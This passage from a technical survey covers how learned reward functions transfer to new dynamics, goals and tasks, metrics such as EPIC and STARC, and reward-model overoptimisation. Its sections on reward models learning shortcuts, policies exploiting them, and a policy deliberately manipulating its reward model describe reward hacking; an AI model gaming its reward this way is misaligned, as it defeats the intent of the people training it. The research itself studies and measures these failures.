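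Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on that reward under new dynamics was optimal. A version whose reward also depended on the action did only slightly better than random behaviour.

They then moved the wall in a simulated maze, so an agent that had learned to go round it on the left now had to go right. Only state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. The other learned rewards led the agent along the old path, which was now blocked. In the hardest test, the researchers learned a reward from a four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward turned the body round and crawled with the hind legs. It scored 130, less than half the 316 scored by a policy trained on the true reward, but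 well above the −59 scored by a policy that imitated the original gait.

Even without transfer, restricting the learned reward to depend only on the state lowered AIRL's score on HalfCheetah from 1,840 to 892. HalfCheetah's penalty for effort depends on the action, which may explain the drop.

Gleave and colleagues got much worse results from AIRL on the maze task. Policies trained alongside the state-only reward did well, with an average return of −5.4. But new policies trained on the frozen reward scored −27 in the original maze, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward, so relearning failed even before the wall was moved. The theorem describes the reward AIRL would reach at its optimum, and the maze result suggests that training runs can end up far from it.

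### New starting points and goals

A task can also change while the dynamics stay the same. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested AIRL with new starting positions and goals. In the simplest task, an agent moves on a plane towards a goal at the centre, and the four demonstrations form an X. AIRL's reward was high along the X and low everywhere else. A new policy trained on this reward ended at an average squared distance of 0.08 from the goal when it started from the original positions. That figure rose to 0.53 from new positions off the X, with large differences between the three runs.

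AIRL's reward put the goal in the right place, but it was nearly flat away from the demonstrations, so it gave the policy no direction there. After three times as much training, the policy found the X, followed it to the centre and got the distance back down to 0.08. The theorems on shaping and redistribution concern the best possible policy under a reward, but in practice training also has to reach that policy in a reasonable time.

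Szot and colleagues' own method, BC-IRL, judges a reward by what it teaches:

1. Update the policy using the current reward.
2. Measure how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's.
3. Adjust the reward so that the next update brings them closer.

The policy explores as it learns, so the reward has to guide it from places the expert never visited. On the plane, this produced a reward shaped like a smooth bowl centred on the goal, and with new starting positions the distance to the goal was 0.04.

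Another experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target within 20 steps. The 100 demonstrations had targets inside a cube with 20 cm sides. In the hardest test, the cube had 55 cm sides and about 21 times the volume.

| Targets | New policy on BC-IRL reward | New policy on AIRL reward | AIRL's original policy, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cube as the demonstrations | 100% | 96% | – |
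| 40 cm cube | 100% | 94% | 57% |
| 55 cm cube | 76% | 34% | 38% |

At 40 cm, training a new policy on AIRL's reward was clearly better than keeping the old policy, but at 55 cm it was no better. The two methods performed almost identically on the original targets, so testing there would not have shown which reward would transfer. Both methods learned rewards that depend only on state. This restriction protects against new dynamics, but it was not enough to protect against new goals.

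### New objects, with some help

Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, got learned rewards to work on new objects in three families of simulated robot tasks. They learned a reward for picking up and placing 74 objects and reused it on 1,600 others. They did the same with taps, going from 10 to 50 new ones, and with cabinet doors, going from 4 to 6 new ones. In each family, new policies trained on the reused reward did better than policies rewarded only for completing a stage of the task. On picking and placing and on taps, the policies trained on the reused reward did about as well as policies trained on rewards that experts wrote by hand.

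DrS changes what the discriminator compares. In ordinary adversarial imitation, the policy eventually matches the expert, and the discriminator can do no better than guess. Its output is then one half for everything, which is useless for training anyone else. DrS trains its discriminators to separate successful attempts from failed ones, and that difference doesn't disappear as the policy improves. There is one discriminator for each stage of the task, such as grasping the object or moving it to its destination, and the reward for reaching state s′ in stage k is

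$$R(s') = k + \tfrac{1}{3}\tanh\left(D_k(s')\right)$$

where D_k is that stage's discriminator. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, a state in stage 1 scores between 0.67 and 1.33, and one in stage 2 between 1.67 and 2.33. However wrong the discriminators are, a later stage always scores higher than an earlier one.

The stage number k comes from hand-written checks, such as whether the gripper is holding the object, and these checks also run while a policy trains on the new objects. So people specify what the robot should achieve and in what order, and the learned part only measures progress within a stage. When Mu and colleagues treated picking and placing as a single stage, the reward failed to train policies on new objects. The training and test tasks also share a definition of success. DrS is good evidence that learned guidance can transfer between objects of different shapes, but people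 supply the goal, which avoids most of the identification problem.

### A wrong reward that still works

A reward model can transfer for the wrong reasons. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward model on a grid world where an agent gets a reward of 1 for moving onto a goal block, which appears in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The labels were the true rewards from an expert's play, so they contained no human error.

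The researchers measured how much the reward model's output depended on each pixel in the pictures before and after a move. It depended almost entirely on the picture after the move. This was odd, because an agent standing on the goal hides it, so that picture no longer shows where the goal was. They guessed that the model had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if not, and tested this with made-up pictures. With the goal deleted, the output was close to 1, though the agent had not reached a goal. With two goals, one of them under the agent, it was close to 0 when it should have been 1. With many goals, it was strongly negative.

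They then used this reward model to train a policy in a world with a goal in both corners. The model's outputs were wrong throughout, at about 0 on a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. Yet the policy did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward, because covering a goal still earned more reward than not covering one.

Michaud and colleagues predict that the reward model would fail if the environment contained an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. The model would score the empty screen as a success, so the best policy under the model would be to destroy the goals, which earns a true reward of 0. They didn't build this environment, but the test with the deleted goal strongly supports the prediction.

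A reward model for the Atari game Seaquest learned a similar shortcut, relying mostly on the score display. With the display removed, its output became noisy. A policy trained on this noisy output still scored 540, compared with 934 for a policy trained on the true reward. So a large change in a reward model's output does not reliably predict a change in behaviour. A useful test would have to ignore harmless differences, such as potential shaping, and detect those that change behaviour.

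### Measuring the difference without training a policy

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance between reward functions for this purpose. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes potential shaping by converting each reward R to a standard form C:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\left[m(s') - \bar{m}\right]$$

Here m(s) is the average reward for a move out of state s when the action and the next state are both drawn at random, and m̄ is the average of m over randomly drawn states. Suppose shaping raises the potential of s by 1. This lowers R(s,a,s′) by 1, but it also lowers m(s) by 1, and since the formula subtracts m(s), the two changes cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

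$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite ones. If both rewards depend only on the state reached, the correction for shaping is a constant, so the distance depends only on the correlation between the raw rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to compare a large pretrained model's scores with the true reward.

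EPIC can detect differences between rewards that don't show up in behaviour in one environment. Gleave and colleagues constructed two rewards for a 3-by-3 grid that have the same best policy if every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for one of them is to take a longer route to avoid a cliff. Training policies on the non-slippery grid would suggest that the rewards are equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

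They also applied EPIC to the maze, with rewards learned by several methods from computer-generated data. Each return is an average of nine training runs, and returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance from true reward | New policy, original maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
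| AIRL, state only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Rewards with a small EPIC distance from the true reward transferred well. Rewards learned from comparisons also did much better than those learned from demonstrations, as the theory suggests, though the data came from a program with access to the true reward, not from people. The table is weaker evidence for EPIC itself, because the rewards that failed after the wall moved had already failed in the original maze. Relearning would also have revealed these failures, but it requires training new policies.

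EPIC comes with a guarantee. In an environment with finitely many states, the true reward lost by following the learned reward's best policy is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K is large if the best policies often make transitions that were rare in the sample. With transitions sampled uniformly in an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, K could be as high as 40,000, and the guarantee would then be worthless unless the distance was almost zero.

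The dependence on the sample is also a practical problem. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on it failed, with returns around −30. When the sample came from random movement, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was only 0.02, smaller than for either of the rewards that worked. Mixing in an expert's movements, which often got the agent past the wall, raised the distance to 0.40. Someone who doesn't know where a reward model's errors are may not think to sample there.

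Sampling more widely can produce impossible transitions. EPIC's standard form combines states at random, so it may evaluate the reward for a home robot that teleports across the room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) points out that a learned reward's output for such a transition is likely to be arbitrary, since the training data contained nothing like it. The paper's proposed distance, DARD, uses a model of the environment to draw next states that are at least roughly possible. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD predicted policy performance better than EPIC did. However, DARD assumes that the dynamics won't change much between training and use, whereas EPIC includes impossible transitions because a new environment might make them possible.

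*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) removes the effects of S′-redistribution as well as potential shaping. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large one guarantees that some choice of policies leads to a large loss. EPIC lacks the second guarantee. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.86 for a STARC distance, against 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD.

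The STARC distance between two rewards therefore depends on the environment. The true and faulty rewards for the cup are at distance zero on the polished floor, where they favour the same behaviour, and far apart on the waxed one. To predict transfer, one has to compute the distance using the new environment's dynamics, or at least samples from them. Estimates can also be noisy in large environments. On Reacher, a simulated arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself at 0.90, although the true distance is 0. Their estimates were 1.38 for an unrelated random reward and 1.71 for the opposite reward, so they ranked the three correctly despite being inaccurate.

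All of these distances compare the learned reward with a reference, which in a benchmark is usually the true reward. When the true reward isn't available, Gleave and colleagues suggest using a proxy, such as a reward model trained on a much larger set of human judgements. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if a learned reward is 0.05 from the proxy and the proxy is 0.10 from the true reward, the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the true reward. But measuring the proxy's distance from the true reward also requires the true reward, so the proxy has the same weakness as a gold reward model.

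## Do reward models trained on broad data judge new tasks correctly?

Developers of large reward models start from a network pretrained on a lot of text, images or video. Before training on any preferences, a language model can already describe a polite refusal, and a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can identify an open drawer. Developers hope that preference data then only has to pick out concepts the network already has, and that these concepts apply to tasks outside the data. Pretraining might make training more likely to find a sensible reward, but it doesn't remove the identification problem.

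Researchers use the word "generalisation" for three different changes:

- New inputs. The task and the standard stay the same, but the material looks different. A reward model trained on short chats has to score long ones, or chats in another language.
- New tasks. A reward model trained on maths has to judge code, or one trained on videos of a robot stacking cups has to judge it opening a drawer.
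- New preferences. The same answer deserves a different score because this user wants something else.

Most studies check only whether the reward model ranks answers correctly. A few train a policy on the transferred reward, which is a harder test.

### From one preference dataset to another

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind. Three datasets are about helpful answers and three about harmless ones. The datasets differ in both their inputs and their preferences. Prompts in HelpSteer3 average 565 tokens (pieces of words) and preferred answers 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People judged the answers in both of these datasets, while GPT-4 judged those in UltraFeedback. The study doesn't separate the effects of these differences, and it didn't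 train any policies.

Its setting is weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the training data for a larger one. This setup stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

1. Train a small reward model, the teacher, on half of a dataset with the original labels.
2. Have the teacher label the other half, with a probability for each pair.
3. Train a larger reward model, the student, on the teacher's labels.

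The teachers had one to two billion parameters and the students eight billion, from the Llama and Qwen families of open models.

The home gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on held-out pairs from the training dataset. The away gain is the same difference on another dataset. The net transfer score is the away gain minus any shortfall at home, so a student that is 5 points better than its teacher away and 2 points worse at home scores 3.

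In some cases the student improved at home and barely moved, or got worse, elsewhere:

| Training dataset | Test dataset | Student | Home gain | Away gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | Llama | 1.74 | 0.60 |
| Anthropic Harmless | RAIL | Llama | 3.09 | 0.00 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic Harmless | Qwen, with an added reward for confident predictions | 1.23 | −0.39 |

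The cases above are the bad ones. Usually, the student's improvement over its teacher carries over to the other dataset. With plain training on the teacher's labels, the student beat its teacher there in 22 of the 24 transfers. In 17 of the 24, it did better relative to the teacher than it had on the dataset it was trained on.

Accuracy itself carries over less well. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 got 75.74% of pairs right at home and 54.42% on Anthropic Helpful, where a coin would get 50%. Le and colleagues split such losses into two parts. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels gets 72.64% there, and one trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels gets 60.98%. The student's shortfall is therefore

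$$72.64 - 54.42 = (72.64 - 60.98) + (60.98 - 54.42) = 11.66 + 6.56$$

Changing the dataset lowered performance by 11.66 points, and using the teacher's labels lowered it by another 6.56. Averaged over all the transfers, the two drops are 5.22 and 1.15 points. Better labels for the training dataset would recover only the smaller drop, which comes from the teacher's labels.

### Staying close to the pretrained network

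Le and colleagues suspect that training on a single dataset replaces broadly useful features of the pretrained network with features specific to that dataset. Their remedy, representation anchoring, adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the teacher's labels} + \lambda \cdot \text{mean}\left[(h - h_0)^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the activity in the student's last layer as it processes an answer, and $h_0$ is the activity in a frozen copy of the pretrained network given the same answer. The copy is needed only during training.

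For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, anchoring raised the away gain on Anthropic Helpful from 1.46 to 8.19 points and the home gain from 1.71 to 3.57. Anchoring was best or tied for best among four methods in 41 of 60 comparisons of home gains, away gains and net scores. The average shortfall against a model trained on the test dataset itself fell less, from 6.37 points to 5.45. Models trained on the original labels have a similar shortfall of 5.22 points, so anchoring mostly undid the harm from weak labels.

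Anchoring didn't always help. When the Llama student was trained on Anthropic Helpful and tested on HelpSteer3, anchoring cut the gain from 4.59 to 2.08. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 got 56.82% on Anthropic Helpful, worse than its teacher's 59.43%, and no anchoring strength or choice of layer fixed this. A Qwen model of the same size trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels got 58.40%, also below the small teacher, so weak labels can't be the whole explanation.

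The evidence on why anchoring helps is suggestive. A simple classifier using the anchored model's internal features correctly predicted preferences in Anthropic Helpful 59.95% of the time, against 55.06% with the plainly trained model's features. But the weakest of the three penalties tried gave the best results, so staying close to the pretrained network isn't good in itself. Penalising changes to the network's weights instead of its activity worked better on UltraFeedback (a gain of 9.03 against 7.93) but much worse on Anthropic Helpful (4.16 against 8.19).

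Le and colleagues also had the Llama reward models choose among four answers to UltraFeedback prompts. The plain model trained on HelpSteer3 picked the top answer 45.17% of the time and the anchored model 48.86%. A plain model trained on UltraFeedback picked it 53.55% of the time.

### Learning to judge several domains at once

If narrow training data is the problem, the obvious answer is to add more domains. This works only in part, because training on one domain can make a reward model worse at another. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, studied generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before naming the better one. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on maths comparisons, then on maths and code, then on maths, code and safety. These are its accuracies on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models:

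| Training data | Safety | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.89 | 86.58 | 86.79 |
| Maths | 68.92 | 96.42 | 91.57 |
| Maths and code | 67.97 | 93.96 | 93.39 |
| Maths, code and safety | 82.16 | 92.62 | 93.80 |

Training on maths alone improved accuracy at judging code, a new task, by almost 5 points and lowered accuracy on safety by 3. This seems reasonable, since checking a proof and checking a program both involve following steps, while judging safety depends more on what the user intends. Each later addition to the training data lowered accuracy on maths.

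Su and colleagues explain the losses by conflicting gradients. Let $g_m$ and $g_s$ be the gradients of the maths and safety losses, and $\lambda_m$ and $\lambda_s$ their weights in the mixture. One small training step of size $\eta$ changes the maths loss by about

$$-\eta\left[\lambda_m \|g_m\|^2 + \lambda_s \, g_m \cdot g_s\right]$$

Suppose both weights are 0.5 and $\|g_m\|^2 = 1$. If the two gradients are unrelated, the maths loss falls by $0.5\eta$. If $g_m \cdot g_s = -0.6$, it falls by only $0.2\eta$, and if $g_m \cdot g_s = -1.4$, it rises by $0.2\eta$. The accuracies are consistent with this explanation, but a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself prove that the gradients conflict.

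They instead train a separate specialist for each domain, then combine the specialists into a single student model. The student writes critiques, and the specialist in the relevant domain grades every token. Adding safety data lowered the student's average score on four maths tests by 0.97 points, compared with 2.96 points under ordinary mixed training. Maths critiques are long and made up 63% of the tokens, and without a correction for this imbalance, accuracy on code was 3.43 points lower.

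Results were mixed on domains that none of the specialists had trained on. Accuracy on ordinary chat was 59.43% before any of this training, 58.14% after mixed training and 60.98% with the specialists' grading. For creative writing, the specialists' student was more accurate than the mixed model at picking the best of several pieces (52.32% against 47.02%) but less accurate on pairs (64.96% against 67.72%). Getting better at three domains therefore did little to improve judging in a fourth. These figures all measure judging accuracy, and no policy was trained on the rewards.

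### When the same answer should get a different score

A lawyer drafting documents and a youth worker planning a safety workshop might both ask what armed robbery is. A terse legal definition suits the lawyer, and a long, chatty explanation suits the workshop. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built 1,097 test cases of this kind to see whether reward models adjust their scores to a stated preference:

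1. Take a question from an existing test set, and have language models write four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure.
2. Have a language model write four versions of the question, each describing a situation that only one of the answers suits.
3. Paraphrase each version twice.

The reward model scores all four answers to one version of the question and gets credit only if the suitable answer scores highest. This is best-of-n accuracy with n = 4, so random guessing would give 25%. A reward model that always ranked the four answers in the same order would also get exactly 25%, because its top-ranked answer suits one version in four. It would get exactly 50% on pairs, so judging answers by general quality alone can't raise the score above chance.

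The best of the 24 reward models, Qwen3-235B, scored 49.27%. It is a general-purpose language model that Zhou and Li prompted to rank the answers. Skywork-Reward-V2, a dedicated reward model about one-thirtieth the size, scored 49.16%, so size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Both models got about 70% of pairs right. Their best-of-n scores are much lower because giving one unsuitable answer too high a score makes a model fail the whole set.

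Wording also affected some models' rankings more than others. Skywork-Reward-V2 put all four answers in the same order for all three paraphrases 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B. Some of Qwen's instability may come from the test, which shuffled the answers before each ranking. A model can also rank consistently but inaccurately. One model derived from a policy trained directly on preferences kept its order 59% of the time but had a best-of-n accuracy of 31%. Both results would be expected if its scores hardly depended on the stated preference.

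Language models wrote the questions and answers and did most of the quality control, and people checked a random 20%. Some cases may have no clear answer even for a careful human judge, so the highest attainable score is probably below 100%. The questions state every preference explicitly, so the test can't measure how a reward model would treat a user who wants something unusual and doesn't mention it. Zhou and Li didn't train any policies, so it is still unknown how much a reward model that gets half of these cases wrong would harm a policy trained with it.

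### A language policy trained on transferred rewards

*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained policies using a learned reward predictor, a small network that takes text representations from a pretrained encoder. The predictor links each new question to similar questions with known results and predicts whether an answer is correct. During reinforcement learning, 20% of the training questions use true rewards, and the predictor supplies rewards for the other 80%. The baseline is a policy trained on only the 20% with true rewards.

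To test new inputs, they used three question sets the predictor had not seen. With a three-billion-parameter policy, average accuracy rose from 64.44% to 66.96%, close to the 67.19% of a policy trained with all the true rewards. To test new tasks, they trained the predictor only on general question answering and used it to train a policy on maths. Accuracy rose from 77.36% to 80.79%. In the reverse direction, from maths to question answering, accuracy rose from 73.95% to 76.80%.

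This looks like successful transfer, but one of their checks makes it hard to say how much the predictor contributed. They flipped each predicted reward with a fixed probability but left the true rewards unchanged. At a probability of one half, the predicted rewards carry no information. Yet with a smaller policy on familiar datasets, this lowered the average score by only 1.01 points, leaving more than 4 points of the method's 5.38-point advantage over the baseline. Perhaps practice on more questions helps even when most of the rewards are noise.

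The cross-task runs need the same coin-toss comparison before anyone can credit their gains to the transferred reward. Errors in a consistent direction did lower the score, which fell by 21 points when the researchers flipped 90% of the predictions.

### Scoring robots from video

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recordings of 14 types of real robots. Each model receives an instruction and a video, and scores the final result from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success). The main measure is the average distance between the model's score and the correct score, which people had checked. If all five scores were equally common, answering 3 every time would give an error of 1.2.

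Lee and colleagues trained two of the 22 themselves, on 45,072 scored recordings. Existing robot datasets contain mostly successes, so they had to create examples of failure. For instance, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short, so that the robot appeared to stop partway.

The test set shares no task descriptions with the training set, so it tests reward models on new tasks. It is a weak test of how they handle new robots, at least for the researchers' own models, because every dataset in it also supplied training videos.

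Their larger model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error at 0.665. GPT-5 mini followed at 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics, came eleventh at 0.906. These models are from 2025, and stronger ones are now available. Errors varied widely between robots and scenes. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.395 on one set of picking and stacking tasks and 1.491 on a set in which a robot pushes objects around without gripping them. RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.394 on a two-armed robot handling towels. Some of these sets contain only 50 to 100 recordings, so the individual figures are rough, but they show that a model with a low average error can still do badly on a particular robot.

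The manufactured failures were essential. This table gives the errors of the smaller model, RoboReward 4B, with and without them. RoboArena is the part of the test set with natural failures, all on a single type of robot.

| Training | Error on RoboArena | Error overall |
|---|---|---|
| No robot training | 0.929 | 1.032 |
| Without manufactured failures | 0.797 | 1.450 |
| With manufactured failures | 0.806 | 0.845 |

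Training without the manufactured failures improved the model on RoboArena but made it worse overall than the network it started from. Every training video from outside RoboArena was then a success with a score of 5, so the model probably learned to give high scores to anything that looked like those videos. Testing only on RoboArena would have missed the overall decline, because the model did slightly better there than the version trained with the failures.

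### Does offline accuracy predict what a robot learns?

Lee and colleagues first tested this in simulation. They saved a reward model at several stages of its training, measured each version's error on held-out recordings, and used each version to train policies on three tasks. Reward model accuracy and policy performance had a correlation of 0.83. But these were versions of one model, from untrained to fully trained, and they judged tasks from their own training data. The result shows that a poor reward model trains a poor policy, but it is weaker evidence about how to choose between two good reward models or whether they transfer to new tasks.

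The real-robot experiment is more informative about transfer. The researchers froze RoboReward 8B and used it to improve a robot arm's policy on two tasks that were not in its training data. For comparison, they repeated the training with a person's success labels and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The figures are success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
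|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

With 20 trials, each success adds 5 percentage points, so the small differences mean little. The gains from RoboReward 8B are far too large to be luck in the trials, and they come from a policy trained on the transferred reward. However, the training data included several thousand recordings of the same type of robot arm.

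In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that the same reward model gave no benefit. They trained policies in a simulator on tasks held out from their own reward models' training, and queried a frozen reward model every ten steps instead of once at the end.

| Source of reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 55.62% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.37% |
| Qwen3-VL without robot training | 54.37% |
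| Progress model from Wu and colleagues | 58.94% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.69% |

RoboReward 8B was trained to score whole attempts but was used here for moment-to-moment feedback, and the simulator's images may also have differed from its training images. The differences in results are small, and each figure comes from a single training run. Repeated evaluations of the same policy varied by about two points, and even the simulator's own reward added only five. The results support the conclusion that RoboReward 8B didn't help here, but not that it did harm.

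The progress model needed no human scores. Wu and colleagues took videos from 24 sources, sampled eleven evenly spaced frames from each video, and labelled each frame by its position in the video, so a frame halfway through counts as 0.5. This assumes the robot gets steadily closer to its goal, which is wrong whenever it pauses or corrects a mistake.

The model put 80.1% of pairs in the right order on recordings of the simulated robot, although its average error, the usual measure of accuracy, was 0.302 on held-out frames. If those frames were as evenly spread as the training frames, answering 0.5 every time would have given a lower error of 0.273, but a constant answer can't order anything. A policy learns from which states score higher, so average error can make a usable reward look worthless. It may also be a poor basis for comparing different reward models, despite the correlation of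 0.83 between versions of one model.

Wu and colleagues trained two other reward models, one to detect completion and one to identify which of two frames is closer to the goal. Adding all three rewards gave 55.31%, which was worse than using any one of them alone and no better than skipping the extra training.

On real robots, they used the progress model differently. They recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, scored them with the model, and trained the policy to copy the high-scoring ones. Success rose on all four tasks, including from 46.7% to 61.7% for opening a drawer. When Qwen3-VL without robot training did the scoring instead, success at opening the drawer fell from 46.7% to 18.3%. But success at pulling a tissue from a box rose from 8.3% to 95.0%, slightly better than the 88.3% achieved with the specialised model. A developer could not have predicted from the model's general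 quality that broad pretraining would be enough for the tissue task but misleading for the drawer task.

In the simulator, the progress model agreed better with the true state of the task in recordings of the policy after reinforcement learning than in recordings from before it. The model ordered 93.4% of pairs correctly, up from 80.1%. If the policy had been exploiting the reward model's mistakes, agreement should have fallen. But training lasted only 30 rounds and raised success by about three points, so the policy may not have changed enough to exploit them.

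## What happens to true quality as a policy is optimised against a reward model?

A reward model's mistakes can do damage even if nobody tries to exploit them, because ordinary optimisation for a high score also favours outputs that the model scores too highly.

Suppose response A has a true quality of 1 and is scored correctly, while response B has a true quality of 0 but the reward model overrates it by 2. Best-of-n keeps B because it scores 2 and A scores 1. If the reward model had underrated B by 2 instead, best-of-n would have dropped B and the error would have done no harm. So even if the errors average zero over all responses, they don't average zero over the responses that best-of-n keeps.

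The effect grows with n. Suppose the score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| n | Average score of the chosen response | Average true quality | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Half of the gain is error because quality and error vary equally. In general, a response with score s has an average quality of

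$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

where σ_q and σ_e are the standard deviations of quality and error. If the errors had three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the gain would be real. But quality would still go up with the score, however hard one optimised. Independent normal noise makes optimisation disappointing without ever making it harmful, so it can't explain why quality falls in real experiments.

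### The first measurement of the curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the fall with a gold reward model:

1. Take a reward model with six billion parameters and treat its scores as the truth.
2. Use it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score.
3. Train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.
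4. Optimise a language policy against each small reward model, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and track the gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. This is overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

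The starting policy has a gold score of 0. Roughly, α is the rate of improvement and β is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that rate.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why reward should grow in proportion to √KL early in training, where KL is the policy's divergence from the initial policy. A small change to the policy alters its average reward in proportion to the size of the change, but alters the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. Reward in their runs approximately followed this pattern.

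To find the best-of-n peak, set the slope of the curve to zero. With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2,

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta} = 2.5, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta} = 1.25$$

The KL divergence at the peak is 2.5² = 6.25. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues compute it from the number of samples:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Strictly, this is an upper bound, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes. The last term is almost 1 here, so log n ≈ 7.25 and n ≈ 1,400. Drawing 60,000 samples instead would give d ≈ 3.16 and a gold score of 1.16, so the extra computation would make the chosen responses slightly worse.

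For reinforcement learning, take α = 1 and β = 0.4. Then

$$\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} = e^{1.5} \approx 4.48, \qquad R = \beta d \approx 1.79$$

and the KL divergence at the peak is about 20.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n in the experiments, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. A policy can change its wording in ways unrelated to the reward, and all of those changes add to the KL divergence, so a larger divergence doesn't make reinforcement learning riskier. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against the small reward model's score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

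The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported. It was chosen after several alternatives had been tried, and it can't be right near the start of training, where it gives an infinite slope.

### What moved the peak

β fell smoothly for both methods as reward models got larger. In the best-of-n example, halving β to 0.1 doubles the peak score to 2.5 and moves the peak from 1,400 samples to about 200 billion. α also varied smoothly with the reward model's size for best-of-n, but a single α fitted every size for reinforcement learning.

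More data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss on held-out pairs only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

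A policy with six billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warn that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow the same curves.

Their sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" show both the problem and a limit of the method. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which the small reward model scored at 0.90 and the gold reward model at −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, which the gold reward model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold reward model evidently makes mistakes too, and the curves measure agreement with it rather than with people.

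### Checking one half of the data against the other

Bai and colleagues looked for overoptimisation without a gold reward model. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies on one reward model, the training model, and scored the results with the other, the test model. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the training model's scores were higher. Larger reward models, up to 52 billion parameters, were more robust.

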